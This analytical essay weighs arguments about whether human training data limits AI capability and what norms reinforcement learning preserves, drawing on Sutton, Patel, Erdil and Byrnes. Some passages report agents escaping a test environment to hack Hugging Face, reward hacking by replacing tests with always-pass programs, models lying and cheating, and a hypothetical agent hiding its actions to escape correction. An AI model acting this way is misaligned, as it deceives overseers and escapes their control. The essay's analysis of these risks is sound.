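Some sceptics use the arguments about experience and human data to dismiss the danger of AI. *IABIED Book Review* describes people who accept that general intelligence is powerful but think superintelligence is impossible, very hard to build, or too distant to be worth thinking about. Applied to language models, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

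- A dangerous AI system would have to be a general agent, able to handle situations nobody prepared it for.
- A general agent has to keep learning from experience, but language models stop learning when developers release them.
- RL before release can't make up for this, because the human prior caps what it can achieve.
- The present path will therefore not lead to dangerous general agents.

A system can do harm without being general. Page (2026), in *What AI progress teaches us about human psychology*, cites an incident in which OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. The agents needed skill with computers to do this, but they didn't need to be able to learn every job.

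Most of the other evidence bears on the claimed cap:

| Evidence | Premise it bears on | Effect on the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Animals that learn throughout life | General agents keep learning | Supports it |
| In-context learning | Released models stop learning | Weakens it a little, since models adapt but do not retain what they learn |
| Go | The human prior is a cap | Refutes the strong version, gives some support to the weaker one |
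| RL on small language models | The human prior is a cap | Mostly against it, though RL can lose rare solutions |
| Proofs of 2026 | The human prior is a cap | Strongly against it in mathematics |
| Models trained on old texts | The human prior is a cap | Little effect, because the models are so small |

The premise about learning after release holds up better than the premise about a cap, but it partly describes how companies choose to run their models. Khurram Javed told Sequoia that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, updates some of its models with data from users. He considers this an inefficient kind of continual learning because the company pools data from many users and nobody can teach their own copy. Updating a model on one example at a time tends to destroy what it already knows, and Javed says fixing this will require new algorithms.

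### Sutton's other route

Even if every premise were true, the argument would apply only to systems built on language models. Sutton expects more capable systems to be built another way. He told Sequoia that fluent language is about a fifth or a quarter of intelligence, and that the rest is "within reach".

In his 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton argued that AI, or people augmented by it, will inevitably succeed humanity as it is now. His argument has four steps, none of which depends on language models: no government or organization speaks for all of humanity, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions, they will not stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

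Sutton encourages people to feel positive about this, and thinks they could choose to regard AI systems as their offspring. Patel accepted all four steps but did not share his optimism. He pointed out that the Nazis were human too, so kinship does not guarantee good values, and suggested giving AI systems sound values as parents try to do with children. Sutton asked whether everyone agrees on any values. Accepting Sutton's criticism of language models therefore gives a reader reason to doubt one route to superintelligence, but not to expect that superintelligence will never come.

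Language models may also lead to systems that learn from experience. In his essay on the interview, Patel wrote that if language models reach general intelligence first, the successors they build will almost certainly follow Sutton's vision. A limit on what language models can learn would then not apply to the systems they help design.

### The opposite inference and Patel's forecast

The evidence in favour of pretraining supports the opposite conclusion. If a base model sometimes succeeds at a task, a verifier can recognize success, and each attempt takes little time and few resources, RL can train the model to perform well above human level at that task. Mathematics meets all three conditions. How soon AI becomes dangerous then depends largely on which other activities meet them.

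Patel thinks AI research is one of them. Early in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI systems might match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects them to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

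The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason. Two years earlier, Patel had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, why language models that knew so much did not make discoveries by connecting ideas from different fields. In 2026 they made hundreds of such discoveries. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability.

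He argues that the ability also matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand things more than they want to settle a long list of conjectures, while AI companies mainly want a training method that works better, whether or not anyone understands why. His example is the transformer, published in 2017. Many researchers had already seen that attention could speed up training and carry information across long texts, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If so, persistent agents that only combine known ideas could speed up AI research a great deal, even if human concepts did limit them.

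Patel also cites evidence that this has begun. The evaluation organization METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year before, probably in large part because of its use of AI. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

### Whether AI research can be checked

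Eleven days later, Patel (2026) answered his critics in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*. One of them, Cindy Wu, had argued that the hard part of AI research is turning a vague goal into a measure that a system cannot cheat. Patel replied with several measures that he thinks track general ability: the loss on text kept out of training, how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it solves, and how quickly a model trained only on text up to 1700 could work out general relativity.

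Patel grants that current models are worse than people at almost everything, and says GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't be his video editor. He argues that narrow skill at AI research would still produce general improvements, because learning algorithms are general. For example, researchers invented the transformer for translation, but it also worked for images. He imagines a single year bringing as much progress as came between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

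Wu also doubted that AI could supply the data. Patel cites a study he ran with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, which compared data sets and network designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did, and the data had improved mainly through filtering and synthetic text. AI researchers do that work without being experts in other fields, so Patel expects AI systems to be able to do it too.

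These measures are real, but they are weaker than a proof checker. The model with the higher score before RL is not always the best one after RL. The experiments are also expensive. Patel says his study used up to about $100,000 of computing. If each of the 25,600 attempts in one TTT-Discover run cost that much, the run would cost about $2.6 billion. Many useful experiments are far cheaper, but the best test of a new training method is to train a large model with it, and a company can do that only a few times a year.

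### Open-ended work and longer timelines

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. They point out that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks that are easy to verify. In their own first test, frontier agents did open-ended AI research and wrote papers about it, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

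That result counts against the claim that AI can already do a researcher's whole job. It weakens Patel's argument less, because an AI company can profit from a better training method that nobody could turn into a good paper. Kapoor and colleagues, who also take the automation of AI research seriously, plan to repeat the test with newer models, which should show whether the gap is closing.

They also expect human and organizational change to determine how fast AI transforms society. AI might speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials would still take years. This is a better argument about benefits than about dangers, since an agent can break into computers without a regulator's approval. Partly for that reason, they want societies to become more resilient instead of relying on aligned models alone.

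Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts a different step. Patel's scenario needs better AI to make better use of the same computers and roughly the same data, over and over, until the gains multiply many times. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence that the gains would continue for that long. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert through an intelligence explosion before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040.

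His opponent in the discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, puts the chance above 50%. He expects that once AI does the research, weaknesses such as the models' need for huge amounts of data will quickly disappear. Paul Christiano, whose team taught the simulated robot to do backflips, gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow a government within a year, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

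Erdil's forecast is much longer than the others, but he does not base it on a ceiling set by human data. He expects that by 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. He and Kokotajlo agree that even a 20% chance calls for a serious plan.

### Norms that come with human text

The source of a system's prior may affect what it tends to do, as well as what it can do. Steven Byrnes, who rejected the comparison with evolution in the GPT-3 era, argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that pretraining turns observations directly into behaviour. If people in the text usually answer a polite question helpfully, the model does the same. People who act kindly in human writing are seldom scheming, so Byrnes accepts the friendliness of current models as some evidence that they are safe.

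Human text also supplies concepts that developers can use. *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* describes "helpful" and "harmless" as human concepts that developers can bring out in a model with a few examples, though its author doubts that this will work for superintelligence. Human text contains threats and lies too, and Byrnes mentions the death threats from Microsoft's Bing chatbot.

Byrnes then considers how much of a model's ability comes from imitation. In an example with invented numbers, a network has a 1 in 10⁵⁰ chance of writing a difficult proof before training, 0.1% after pretraining, and 30% after RL. Measured in factors of ten, pretraining accounts for 47 of about 49.5, or 95% of the improvement. He concludes that RL mostly selects among patterns the model learned from people.

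Selection can still change a model's character a great deal. Suppose a base model writes honest code 99% of the time and earns a reward of 0.5 for passing half the tests. The other 1% of the time, it replaces the tests with a program that always reports success, earning a reward of 1. As in the earlier example, RL with a penalty would make the model cheat 60% of the time with β = 0.1 and 99.6% of the time with β = 0.05. RL can reinforce rare behavior that earns more reward, whether that is a better proof that takes the model past human ability or a way of cheating that wears away human norms.

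Byrnes thinks this has started. He cites reports from heavy users that models trained with more RL on checkable tasks lie and cheat more than earlier models. Developers can fix the faulty tests that reward cheating, which he expects to help, but he doubts they can remove the effect entirely. The Hugging Face incident is consistent with his view, though one incident is not enough to tell whether RL was the cause.

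In the Diplomacy experiments, a small controlled case, a penalty for departing from human play kept RL from eroding human conventions. Conventions in a board game are not morals, but the result shows that developers can slow this kind of erosion if they accept a system that stays closer to what people do.

### Agents with no human prior

An agent trained by RL alone would have no human norms to begin with. Byrnes illustrates this in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, his 2025 reply to Silver and Sutton, with an agent that sees a man called Ahmed queue for ice cream. The agent learns what Ahmed wants and what queuing leads to, but this knowledge doesn't make it want to queue, or care whether Ahmed gets his ice cream, unless its reward already gives it a reason to.

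People do care, and Byrnes attributes this to social drives that evolution built into the brain's reward system. The Transmitter's *What AI can learn from hunger* (2026) likewise observes that in biological brains, a small set of wants keeps control over a much larger cognitive system. Evolution thus gave animals motives as well as skills and ways of learning. A developer who doesn't use human data has to supply those motives through the reward.

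Byrnes thinks Silver and Sutton's plan for a user-guided reward would fail. In their fitness example, an agent could get more reward by forcing the user to exercise, or by attaching the step counter to a paint shaker. Byrnes grants that developers can correct such mistakes in today's agents by switching them off and changing the reward. But a much more capable agent could foresee the correction and hide what it was doing until nobody could stop it.

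Byrnes combines the two cases in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026). He argues that either language models will always depend mainly on imitation, in which case another kind of AI will become superintelligent instead, or developers will free them from that dependence with methods that pursue results by any available means. He expects ruthlessness in both cases unless someone invents a way to prevent it. He agrees with the sceptics that imitation can achieve only a limited amount, but he is far more worried than they are.

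A commenter on the essay objected that people also invent things by pursuing results, yet social instincts keep most of them from being ruthless. A model that imitated people well enough might acquire both traits and keep its human goals as RL made it more capable. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which millions of language models spend the equivalent of thousands of years in a sealed box, inventing new sciences. He argues that only testing the results of new ideas could reliably determine which ones the models kept, and that centuries of such selection would dilute whatever they had learned from people.

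That answer assumes that selecting for results would not preserve norms. Norms such as honesty can help a group of researchers succeed, so selection might keep some of them, at least where cheating is easy to detect. Nobody has run an experiment close to the one Byrnes describes. The year's proofs do not settle the question either, because a model that goes far beyond its training text would fit the second half of his argument. In *My AGI safety research*, published on 4 December 2026, he still expected a learning algorithm that was different from language models and more powerful.

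Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab could eventually provide better evidence. Ineffable plans to use no human data, so any concern its systems have for people would have to come from their rewards and simulated world. Javed wants Oak Lab's systems to encounter human culture as part of their experience, but according to Byrnes, knowing what people value would not make a system value it too.
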